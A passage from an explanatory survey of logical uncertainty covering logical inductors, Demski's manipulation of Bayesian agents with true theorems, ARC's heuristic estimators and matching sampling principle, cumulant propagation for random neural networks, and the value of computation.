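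In the post's example, a robot has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime number. At first it gives every digit a credence of 1/2, including 2, because it hasn't yet noticed that the digits exclude each other. The ten statements, one for each possible last digit, have 1,024 combinations of truth and falsehood. When the robot proves that at least one of the digits is right, it rules out the combination in which all ten statements are false, and each credence becomes 512/1,023.

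A smaller case shows how further proofs change the credences. Suppose that exactly one of the statements A, B and C is true, and that the agent discovers this in stages:

| What the agent has just proved | Combinations left | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 1/2 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
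| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

The last proof raises the agent's credence in A without mentioning A. If A is the true statement, the two proofs before it moved the agent further from the truth, even though each proved something true.

### Coherence in the limit

No agent can compute coherent credences, but an agent might approach them by revising each credence so that it settles on a limit. In 2012 Demski proposed a prior (a set of starting credences) that an algorithm can approach in this way. The variant that Garrabrant and colleagues use is a procedure that starts a collection with T and picks programs at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. Each program prints a list of sentences. The procedure adds the list to the collection if it is consistent with everything collected so far, and otherwise discards it. Continuing forever almost certainly produces a complete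 and consistent extension of T. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection.

Every sentence that T does not refute has some chance of entering the collection. If a k-bit program prints only that sentence, the sentence's probability is at least 2^−k. Some false sentences therefore have a chance of entering too, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot refute if it is consistent.

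In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed stricter requirements so that observed cases could confirm a general law. One requirement, which goes back to Gaifman, is that the probability that every number has a property should equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to n have it. They proved that probabilities meeting their requirements exist.

In arithmetic, however, even a trial-and-error procedure cannot find probabilities that meet this requirement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each case of it is a theorem and so has probability 1, which means the conjecture must have probability 1 too. The same reasoning, applied to more complicated statements, shows that every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1 and every false one gets 0. An algorithm that approached these values would eventually settle on the right answer to whether any given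 program prints infinitely many symbols, and no trial-and-error procedure can do that for every program. Demski's prior avoids this problem because it does not meet the requirement.

Coherence in the limit also doesn't constrain the agent's credences at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent could give arbitrary credences to a statement about a long computation until it finishes the computation, then move to 0 or 1. Its earlier credences would be useless as estimates. Demski's additional requirement, that by stage n the agent is certain of every theorem with a proof of length n or less, doesn't prevent this.

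### Noticing patterns before proving them

Inductive coherence is meant to prevent this. Let Mₙ(A) be the agent's credence in A at stage n. The definition concerns sequences of sentences that are easy to write down, in the sense that some program prints them in order and reaches the nth within a time polynomial in n. For all such sequences:

- Mₙ(0 = 1) tends to 0.
- If T proves that each Aₙ implies Aₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(Aₙ) settles on a limit.
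- If T proves, for every n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) tends to 1.

Suppose f is a very slow program. Let Aₙ be the sentence that f returns 0 on input n, Bₙ that it returns 1, and Cₙ that it does neither. By the third condition, the agent's credences in these three sentences must eventually add up to about 1, even if the agent can't yet run f on those inputs.

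The agent must also learn to recognise theorems. If every Aₙ is a theorem, exactly one sentence in the triple (Aₙ, 0 = 1, 0 = 1) is true. The credence in 0 = 1 tends to 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) must tend to 1, even if the length of the shortest proof of Aₙ grows faster than exponentially with n. The agent therefore becomes confident in the theorems not much later than the program lists them, without waiting for their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that inductively coherent credences become fully coherent in the limit.

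The guarantee concerns the number of stages, not how long each one takes, and the time for stage n may be exponential in n or worse. At stage n, the algorithm considers 2^n random programs, runs each for 2^n steps and searches for contradictions among proofs of length up to 2^n. Stage 100 would already require more than 10^30 programs, so no bounded agent could use the algorithm.

Inductive coherence also does not require some judgements that people find easy. Without further information, a sensible credence that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7 is 10%. More generally, if a series of computations returns 1 a tenth of the time, and no efficient algorithm predicts the results better than always answering 1/10, the agent should learn to answer 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues knew of an algorithm that learned such frequencies, but did not know how to combine this property with inductive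 coherence. A later kind of algorithm, the logical inductor, achieved both. No efficient betting strategy with limited risk can exploit its changing credences for unlimited profit.

### Betting against incoherent credences

All these proposals let an agent's credences be incoherent for a time, which exposes it to the same kind of sure loss as someone who bought a ticket from Cole that pays if 2^67 − 1 is prime. For example, if A and B are incompatible but the agent hasn't discovered this, it may pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if B is true. At most one of the tickets will pay, so the agent will lose at least 20 cents.

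The usual reply is that the seller has to know that A and B are incompatible. Someone with only the agent's information wouldn't know whether to sell these tickets or buy them. Someone with better information can take money even from a coherent agent. For example, a person who has already seen the result of a horse race can win bets from anyone who hasn't, but this doesn't show that the loser's credences were irrational.

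This reply is persuasive when finding the incompatibility would take years, but much weaker when a minute's thought would have revealed it, because the agent could easily have avoided the loss. A reasonable standard for a bounded agent must therefore account for how much computation a bettor needs to find the profitable bets, as the standard for logical inductors does.

A related betting argument concerns how credences should change. Suppose an agent plans what its credence in x will be if it sees a proof of t. Bayes' rule prescribes P(x and t)/P(t). If the agent plans a different credence, a bettor who knows the plan can combine bets before and after the proof so that the agent loses overall. Demski took a logical version of this argument as one reason to treat proofs like any other evidence and update on them by Bayes' rule.

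### Misleading an agent with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that such an agent is easy to manipulate. Suppose its credences are computable, respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and are never 0 for a theorem. Let x be any sentence in which its credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The simplest version of the argument, which is mainly Garrabrant's, has four steps:

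1. There is a theorem t that the agent considers at most 50% likely if x is true. Otherwise every theorem would be more than 50% likely if x is true, and every refutable sentence less than 50% likely, and this would give a computable rule that separates the two.
2. An opponent finds a proof of t and shows the agent the theorem "x implies t", which follows from t.
3. The agent rules out the cases in which x is true and t is false. This removes at least half the probability of x and none of the probability of "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half.
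4. The agent's new credences meet the same conditions, so the opponent can repeat the process with another theorem.

An agent that starts with a credence of 1/2 in x will have a credence below 0.1% after ten rounds. The opponent can raise it again by doing the same to "not x". If x is independent, the opponent can move the agent's credence up and down forever without showing it anything false. If x has a proof, the agent can be almost certain that x is false until it sees that proof.

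The opponent succeeds by choosing which proved sentences to reveal. Suppose the agent gives x and t credences of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. The opponent has proved t but reveals only that x implies t, which lowers the agent's credence in x to 1/3. Learning t as well would bring it back to 1/2.

A single step of this kind can be quite reasonable. In Demski's example, someone learns that the axiom of choice implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. This may well reduce their confidence in the axiom.

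Demski also considered an agent that updates on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself. An opponent can manipulate that agent too, though not for every sentence, and he later doubted the assumptions behind it in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. Another suggestion was that the agent should consider how the opponent chooses its theorems, just as someone shown only red balls from a pit should ask who is picking them. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a result that rules out some defenses of this kind, and notes that no single theorem needs to halve the odds. If each theorem lowers the odds by only 1%, 69 theorems halve them.

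An agent with no opponent still has to decide which proofs to look for, and Demski's main worry was that it might mislead itself through the order in which it finds them.

### A prior that resists manipulation

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the worst of this. It starts from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive probability. The agent imagines that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time and announces them, skipping any that contradict earlier announcements. Only contradictions that a truth table can reveal count, so the agent can always check for them. When the agent sees its nth proof, and it proves a sentence S, the agent updates on the fact that the nth announcement was S, rather than just on S.

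As long as the announcements have not settled x, nature announces x next with probability at least μ(x). The agent's credence in x therefore never falls below μ(x), and by the same reasoning never rises above 1 − μ(not x). An opponent can still lower the credence by proving that x implies unlikely things, but can't lower it below μ(x).

The credences also converge. For any sentence x, there is a large finite set of sentences such that nature will almost certainly announce x or its negation before it announces any sentence that is outside the set and never settled by the proofs. Eventually the proofs have revealed all the logical relations they ever will within this set, and later proofs hardly change the credence in x. The limit depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees proved, not on their order. If the agent eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is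 coherent with Peano arithmetic.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, pointed out that the probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the limits allow the credence to swing between 1% and 99%. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty", because the agent never learns that someone is choosing what it sees. It expects the next proof to come from μ, however one-sided the earlier proofs have been.

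Logical inductors also resist this kind of manipulation, because an efficient bettor could profit without limit from a credence that kept swinging up and down. But they do not update by Bayes' rule. Demski and Garrabrant think that any agent too small to hold a complete model of its world will have to depart from that rule, and note that such an agent then loses many of the theoretical guarantees for Bayesian learning.

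## Heuristic estimators and the comparison with sampling

In effect, a logical inductor gives the most influence to betting strategies that have predicted well in the past. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not raise the inductor's credence in the conjecture until such arguments had led to many good predictions. The heuristic estimator they want would evaluate the argument itself, much as a computer checks a proof.

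### From checking proofs to weighing arguments

A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of heuristic arguments, and always returns a number, its best guess of Y. To handle a statement, we let Y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so that the guess is a probability. Neither program has to find the proof or the arguments itself. A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question, but an estimator has to accept a set of arguments because different people may find reasons to raise or lower the estimate.

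*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. Before any digits are calculated, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

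If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, a good estimator should have six properties, according to Christiano and colleagues:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for any number c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π) for any numbers a and b.
- Respect for proofs: for every proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments Π contains.
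- Irrelevant arguments: adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: if nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it suggests a relationship. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

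Even linearity is easy to violate. Consider an estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best bounds it has. Let A and B be two quantities that are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also each 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for each. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1, and the estimator returns 1 for their sum. The presumption of independence gives 1/4 for each product, which is consistent with the total.

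### How valid arguments can mislead

Requiring every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth would be too strict, because a valid argument can make a reasonable estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, with no evidence about which. The estimate of A + B + C is then 0. If a proof shows that A = 1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

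An opponent can produce much larger errors by choosing which arguments to present. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 50 equal to 1 and 50 equal to −1. If the opponent proves the values of only the positive terms, the estimate rises from 0 to 50, although every proof is valid and the true sum is 0. Demski's opponent misleads a Bayesian agent with true theorems in a similar way. In the sum example, proving the values of the remaining terms would correct the estimate. In other examples that Christiano and colleagues consider, selected arguments keep an estimator from settling on a reasonable value in any finite time.

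They therefore propose a test that allows for misleading arguments. If mathematicians find an informal argument convincing, such as the one for the number of twin primes below some large N, it should have a formal version that brings the estimate close to the expected value and keeps it there, whatever arguments an opponent adds. Only a major discovery in number theory could justify a large change to the twin prime estimate, so an argument that changes it greatly is probably spurious. An estimator could pass the test on any finite list of examples by having the answers built in, so they suggest testing it on examples its designers have not seen.

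### A circuit that uses an input twice

Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for estimators in a simpler setting, Boolean circuits, which combine bits using operations such as AND and OR. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. Sampling would require running the circuit on about 2^256 random inputs to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512. An estimator that works from the circuit's structure may be able to distinguish them quickly.

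The simplest method treats the two inputs of every gate as independent. To see how this can go wrong, consider a small example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each input is 1 half the time. The first bracket's output, u, and the second's, v, each have a mean of 1/4, and multiplying these means gives an estimate of 1/16. But the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three inputs are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. The estimate is too low because x₂ affects both brackets, so u and v tend to be 1 together.

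The covariance of u and v measures this tendency, and the exact rule for the mean of a product is

E[uv] = E[u] E[v] + Cov(u, v).

We can calculate the covariance from the structure of the circuit. Since x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, Cov(u, v) is E[x₁] × E[x₃] × Var(x₂), or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/8, the correct answer.

In a larger circuit, three or more gates may be related in ways that their covariances do not capture. Statisticians describe such relationships with cumulants. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance, and higher-order cumulants describe how larger groups vary together. For three quantities,

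E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z),

where κ(X, Y, Z) is their third-order cumulant. The method called cumulant propagation carries a selected list of cumulants through a computation step by step, and presumes that the others are 0. A heuristic argument can then take the form of advice about which cumulants to include.

This method can return impossible values. Suppose that exactly one of three events happens, each with probability 1/3. No two can happen together, so each pair has covariance 0 − 1/9 = −1/9. If we presume the third-order cumulant is 0, the formula gives the probability that all three happen as 1/27 − 3 × 1/3 × 1/9 = −2/27, when the correct probability is 0. Christiano and colleagues found that their own version often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1, and did not regard it as an adequate estimator.

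### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who expects the next argument to raise their estimate should raise it now. One way to express this is a property called iterated estimation. If the set Π contains all the arguments in Π′ and possibly more, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

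In the square root example, an estimator that has received only the proof for √101 returns 90.5 for the sum. If we ask it to estimate what it would return after also receiving the proof for √102, it should again return 90.5. It would actually return 90 after receiving that proof, but nothing in the proof for √101 indicates this.

A related property, error orthogonality, says that the estimator's other estimates should not help to predict its error either. For any expressions X and Y, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

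G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If this failed, the estimator could expect to improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with these properties. An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation through a special case that computes G(Y | Π′) whenever it has to estimate G(Y | Π) from Π′. That would not show how well it handles other expressions. The equations also include the estimator's own code, so they are little help in designing one.

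They therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its errors with an actual average over some distribution of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0.

This means that adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce its average squared error. For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The estimator 3b has the right average, and its error, 2a, is unrelated to its value. But it is not accurate with respect to a, because the average of its error times a is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2a to the estimator would remove the error.

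If several arguments lead to different estimates, linear regression can combine them into one that is accurate with respect to each. But the regression depends on how strongly the estimates are correlated, which can be very hard to calculate. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating this correlation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, even for pairs of estimates in one simple family. They conjecture that no efficient method can combine these estimates with perfect accuracy. Their algorithm combines them approximately, but it slows down when some of the estimates are nearly redundant.

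A second case study shows that an accurate estimator can still be unreasonable. The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. For large matrices the permanent is also #P-hard to compute, but the presumption of independence leads to several quick estimates. In the 2 × 2 case they are:

- from the row sums, (a + b)(c + d)/2;
- from the column sums, (a + c)(b + d)/2;
- from the sum of all the entries, (a + b + c + d)²/8.

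For matrices whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, regression estimates the permanent as the row estimate plus the column estimate, minus the estimate from all the entries, plus 1/2. The matrix with rows (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) has a permanent of 0.31, and its row and column estimates are also exactly 0.31. The estimate from all the entries is 1.36, so the regression gives −0.24, even though a matrix of positive numbers cannot have a negative permanent.

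Combining the three estimates by multiplication is natural and avoids negative values, but the result isn't accurate with respect to them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that averaging over a distribution is probably the wrong way to define unpredictable errors, and left open whether there is a better one.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, estimating a program's average output at least as well as random sampling does. One intended application is estimating how often an AI model would produce a catastrophic output. If such outputs are very rare, a random sample will almost never contain one.

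Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it has three properties, each of which occurs in one in a million outputs. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 10^−18, and measuring this directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows from the model's structure that the properties are independent can instead estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total.

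Sampling sets a clear standard for other methods. If we run a program M on 1/ε² random inputs x and average the outputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The centre's first attempt at a matching sampling principle was that, for every family of programs M with adjustable parameters θ, there is an estimator that does as well as this if it has a suitable explanation. For each θ there should be some explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε the estimator meets three conditions:

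- It takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the program.
- Its squared error is at most ε² Var[M(x)].
- It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the estimate from the program's structure and never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

This version fails because π could state the program's average output. The estimator could then return that number immediately and without error, even if it had no understanding of the program.

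The corrected version gives the program a second input c, called the context. The estimator now has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x for a random c, using an explanation that does not depend on c. There can be far too many contexts for a short explanation to list an answer for each. The time limit is unchanged, and the bound on the error becomes

E_c[(estimate for c − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

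The error is an average over contexts because a context might encode a complicated program. We can't expect the estimator to be accurate for every such program without an explanation of how the program works.

Requiring an estimator to be mechanistic restricts it severely. Suppose an explanation suggests that a program's average output is 0 but contains no other information about the program's structure. The estimator then runs the program on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because the runs establish the output for those 100 inputs and give no structural reason to expect the same from the others.

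To see how such an estimator could do as well as sampling, suppose a simple heuristic argument predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. Over 2^100 inputs, a difference this large could not arise by chance, so the Alignment Research Center expects the circuit to have structure that explains it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, in which case π can describe the resulting correlations.

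Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include which bits matter, and the estimator can run the circuit once for each combination. If it has time for only 512 runs, it can count those results and assume that half of the remaining combinations give 1. If the outputs resemble coin flips, the estimate's expected squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples.

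The gain here is modest because the 1,024 outputs have no further pattern to exploit. This is why the principle is only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in general. The centre hopes that such an estimator, if it never does worse than sampling, will do much better on highly structured programs, such as trained neural networks.

### Programs with a time limit

In an important special case of the principle, the parameters θ are themselves a program. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program it is given, runs θ on the inputs c and x and stops it after a million steps if it has not finished, which avoids the halting problem. Under the principle, a single estimator works for every such program, provided that the estimator receives a suitable explanation of the program's structure.

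Solving this case would yield the general principle. Given any other family of programs M with parameters θ, we can write a program θ′ for the universal machine that contains θ and a description of how M uses it. The description has a fixed length, so θ′ is longer than θ by only a constant. To estimate the average output of M, we give θ′ and its explanation to the universal estimator. The explanation is still short enough, and the estimate has the required accuracy.

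In a more ambitious variant, the program is the random context c, so the estimator receives no explanation. Every program has some chance of being chosen, and the permitted error shrinks to 0 as ε does. With enough time, the estimator must therefore get arbitrarily close to the right answer for every program. The Alignment Research Center expects that the estimator would have to search systematically for structure in the program.

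The centre also suggests an approach to the general problem. If a program has structure that would make a simple estimator inaccurate, that structure may allow a shorter description from which one can quickly rebuild the program. An estimator that worked for all programs without such a description could then handle the others by using the short description as the explanation. Nobody has shown that structure always allows such a description.

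### Wide random neural networks

The strongest result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights, where n is the network's width. It then applies a simple function to every number in the result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

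Their method is a form of cumulant propagation, and it never runs an input through the network:

1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Each matrix multiplication produces weighted sums of the previous numbers, so calculate the new cumulants from the old ones by an exact rule.
3. Approximate the function that follows by a polynomial chosen to fit the estimated mean and variance of its input, and use this to estimate the cumulants of its output.
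4. After the last layer, return the estimated means.

The method needs a correction for cumulants that include the same number more than once, such as variances. The covariance of two different numbers in a layer typically shrinks as the network gets wider, so a rough approximation is good enough. Variances do not shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate such terms more precisely. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

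Their theorems cover networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average squared error of order ε². The basic method achieves the same error in time O(n²/ε²), as long as ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to O(n/ε²), about n times faster than sampling. These errors are averages over the random choice of weights, so the method may do badly on some networks.

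Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover, using up to 2^34 (about 17 billion) samples to find the true averages. They measured efficiency by counting arithmetic operations. At width 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order 4. The theorems imply that the advantage would return at greater widths.

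These figures don't translate directly into running time, because steps that account for only a small share of the operations take up most of the time in the current implementation. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work could fix this.

The method's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. In this experiment, the network's last step produced 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was a small probability. Using about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would take, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. At such low probabilities, sampling with that many samples is worse than always guessing 0, because usually no sample exceeds the threshold, and when one does, the estimate is far too high.

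The results do not cover trained networks, because the guarantees depend on independent random weights, whereas training adjusts the weights according to the network's output. In a small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees no longer hold once training begins.

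It is also unknown whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones as the permitted error goes to 0. The method requires a formula for the input distribution, which is not available for most real data.

### What the principle leaves undefined

The most basic objection to the matching sampling principle is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Without this word the principle would be almost trivial, because sampling itself meets the time limit and, on average, the error bound. Forbidding randomness would not help, because an algorithm could choose its test inputs by a fixed rule that looks random and still assume that the other inputs behave the same way.

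The Alignment Research Center admits that it has no definition of "mechanistic", but says that its researchers' views on what counts are clear enough to guide their work. This is reasonable for a particular algorithm. For example, the method for random networks analyses only the weights, so it clearly differs from sampling. But nobody can prove or refute the general principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

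Another objection is that a suitable explanation may exist but be impossible to find. The centre answers with a version of the principle called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices and whose running time is at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm would describe structure in the network as training builds it up. If the two algorithms take equally long, producing the explanation doubles the total running time.

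The evidence that this is possible is limited. By the end of 2025, the centre had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights, but had not solved even this case.

An explanation might also contain claims that the estimator cannot check. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm has access to the selection process but may have no short proof that the network is unusual, so the estimator has to accept the claim without verifying it. For programs that behave like random functions, checking such claims would multiply the estimator's running time by about the length of θ, which is unlikely to be practical. The centre accepts explanations that the estimator cannot verify, as long as the estimates are accurate on average.

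A third difficulty is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand. Sampling works just as well on the rewritten program, but a mechanistic method has to find the structure that obfuscation hides. Christiano and colleagues describe an extreme case in which no efficient algorithm can prove that an obfuscated circuit always outputs 1, even when it does, if strong forms of obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Such a proof would distinguish the circuit from one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input, and the obfuscation prevents this.

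This doesn't rule out a good estimate of the average, since one exception among 2^n inputs hardly changes it. If obfuscation were part of the training process, the explaining algorithm would also receive the program from before and after it was obfuscated. Obfuscation is therefore a more serious problem for an estimator that receives only the finished program.

### Learning from cases and deducing from structure

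If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. Unlike a heuristic estimate, this conclusion holds even if someone has overlooked a correlation. Christiano and colleagues accept that sampling is more convincing than a heuristic estimate. But sampling does not explain why the circuit outputs 1, and it would lead to the same conclusion about any other circuit that gave the same results.

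The two kinds of reasoning also respond differently to the same evidence. Someone might estimate a sum of 2^256 terms as 0, then calculate 1,000 of the terms and find that each is 7. A purely deductive estimator raises the estimate by 7,000, because those terms are part of the sum. Someone who learns from cases might conclude that the other terms are probably 7 too, and raise the estimate to 7 × 2^256. This is sensible if the 1,000 terms were selected at random, but it could be a huge mistake if an opponent chose them.

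Sometimes the checked cases should clearly outweigh the heuristic argument. Suppose that, beyond some very large number, mathematicians check prime after prime and never find another twin. More twins would still be likely according to the heuristic argument, but it would be foolish to keep expecting them. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, for a good enough deductive estimator, there is always an argument that everyone has missed in such cases. That is, if some set of arguments brings the probability of a true statement close to 0, they conjecture that further arguments can raise it again. They doubt that anyone can prove this, because a proof would have to rule out enormous coincidences.

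The stronger requirement that arguments can always bring the probability of a true statement back towards 1 cannot be met. Gödel's construction gives a sentence that amounts to "some set of arguments keeps the probability of this sentence below 1, whatever other arguments are added". If the sentence is true, then arguments can keep the probability of a true statement below 1. If it is false, arguments can always bring its probability back towards 1, even though its negation is true.

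Wu and colleagues note that if deduction can always match sampling, it can do so even for two chess-playing neural networks. Given a record of how each network was trained, a reasoner could estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about the rules and their strategies, without having them play any games.

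## When a guess is good enough to act on

An agent that has an estimate but no proof can act on the estimate or spend more time improving it. Gaifman treated this as an ordinary tradeoff between accuracy and resources, and compared testing a number to testing a stone. Suppose someone needs to know whether a stone from a large collection is of a certain kind. A cheap chemical test is occasionally wrong, and a conclusive analysis is expensive. If the cheap test errs rarely enough for the purpose, it makes sense to rely on it. Similarly, someone who needs to know whether a large number is prime can use a quick test that rarely passes a composite number, such as Rabin's, or do a long calculation that settles the matter.

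Traditional theory treats the two cases differently. One of its rules is that people should base their credences on all the evidence available to them. Whether the number is prime follows from arithmetic that everyone already accepts, so a strict reading of the rule requires the long calculation. It doesn't require the chemical analysis, because nobody can deduce what the stone is made of. Gaifman revised the rule to take account of limited resources, so that a calculation, like a laboratory analysis, can require too many resources to count as available evidence.

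This leaves open how much calculation is too much to expect before acting on a guess. Dividing 91 by 7 takes so little effort that someone who bets 91 is prime without trying it can hardly use the effort as an excuse.

### The value of a computation

Good argued that rational agents should count the cost of thinking among the costs of a decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, reports that he called perfect rationality "type I" and this second kind "type II". Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. The value of a computation is the expected gain from choosing better after it, minus the cost of the delay:

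value = E[estimate of the best option afterwards] − estimate of the best option now − cost.

A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is never worth its cost, however much it would improve the estimates.

For example, suppose an agent gains $100 if it uses a prime number and loses $100 if it uses a composite one. It can also discard the number at no cost. The number is equally likely to be prime or composite. Each round of a primality test takes time worth $10 and exposes a composite number with probability exactly 3/4. If the agent would otherwise use the number, another round saves it $100 whenever the round exposes a composite, so the expected saving is $75 times the chance that the number is composite.

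| Rounds passed so far | Chance that the number is composite | Expected saving from another round | Value after the $10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | $37.50 | $27.50 |
| 1 | 1/5 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | 1/17 | $4.41 | −$5.59 |

It is worth running a second round but not a third. If the number passes both, the agent should use it, although it still has a 6% chance of being composite. If a mistake cost $1,000 instead of $100, two more rounds would be worth running.

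Looking only one step ahead works here because each round is worth less than the one before, but in other problems it can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose a bet wins $1 if the sum of two remote digits of π is even and loses $1 if it is odd. Computing each digit costs 20 cents. Knowing one digit leaves the chances at about fifty-fifty, so computing it seems a waste of 20 cents. Computing both costs 40 cents, but it tells the agent whether to take the bet, and knowing that is worth 50 cents on average.

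### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. Deciding whether that calculation is worth making requires another calculation, and so on without end. Valuing a computation also requires probabilities for the results of computations the agent hasn't finished, and these can't be expected to be coherent, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out.

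In practice the regress has to stop at some rule that the agent follows without evaluating it. One such rule is Simon's satisficing, in which the agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian think this describes some real decision-makers well but doesn't give a general theory of how to decide. Another simple rule is to consider only one further step at a time, roughly estimate its value, and accept occasional mistakes like the one about the two digits.

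Russell and Subramanian's own answer is to move the problem from the agent to its designer. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the agent's environment. Such a program doesn't have to calculate the value of anything. In the primality example, the designer could work out the table once and build in the rule "stop after two passes", so the agent wouldn't have to calculate when to stop. The work of the analysis is spread over every number the agent tests.

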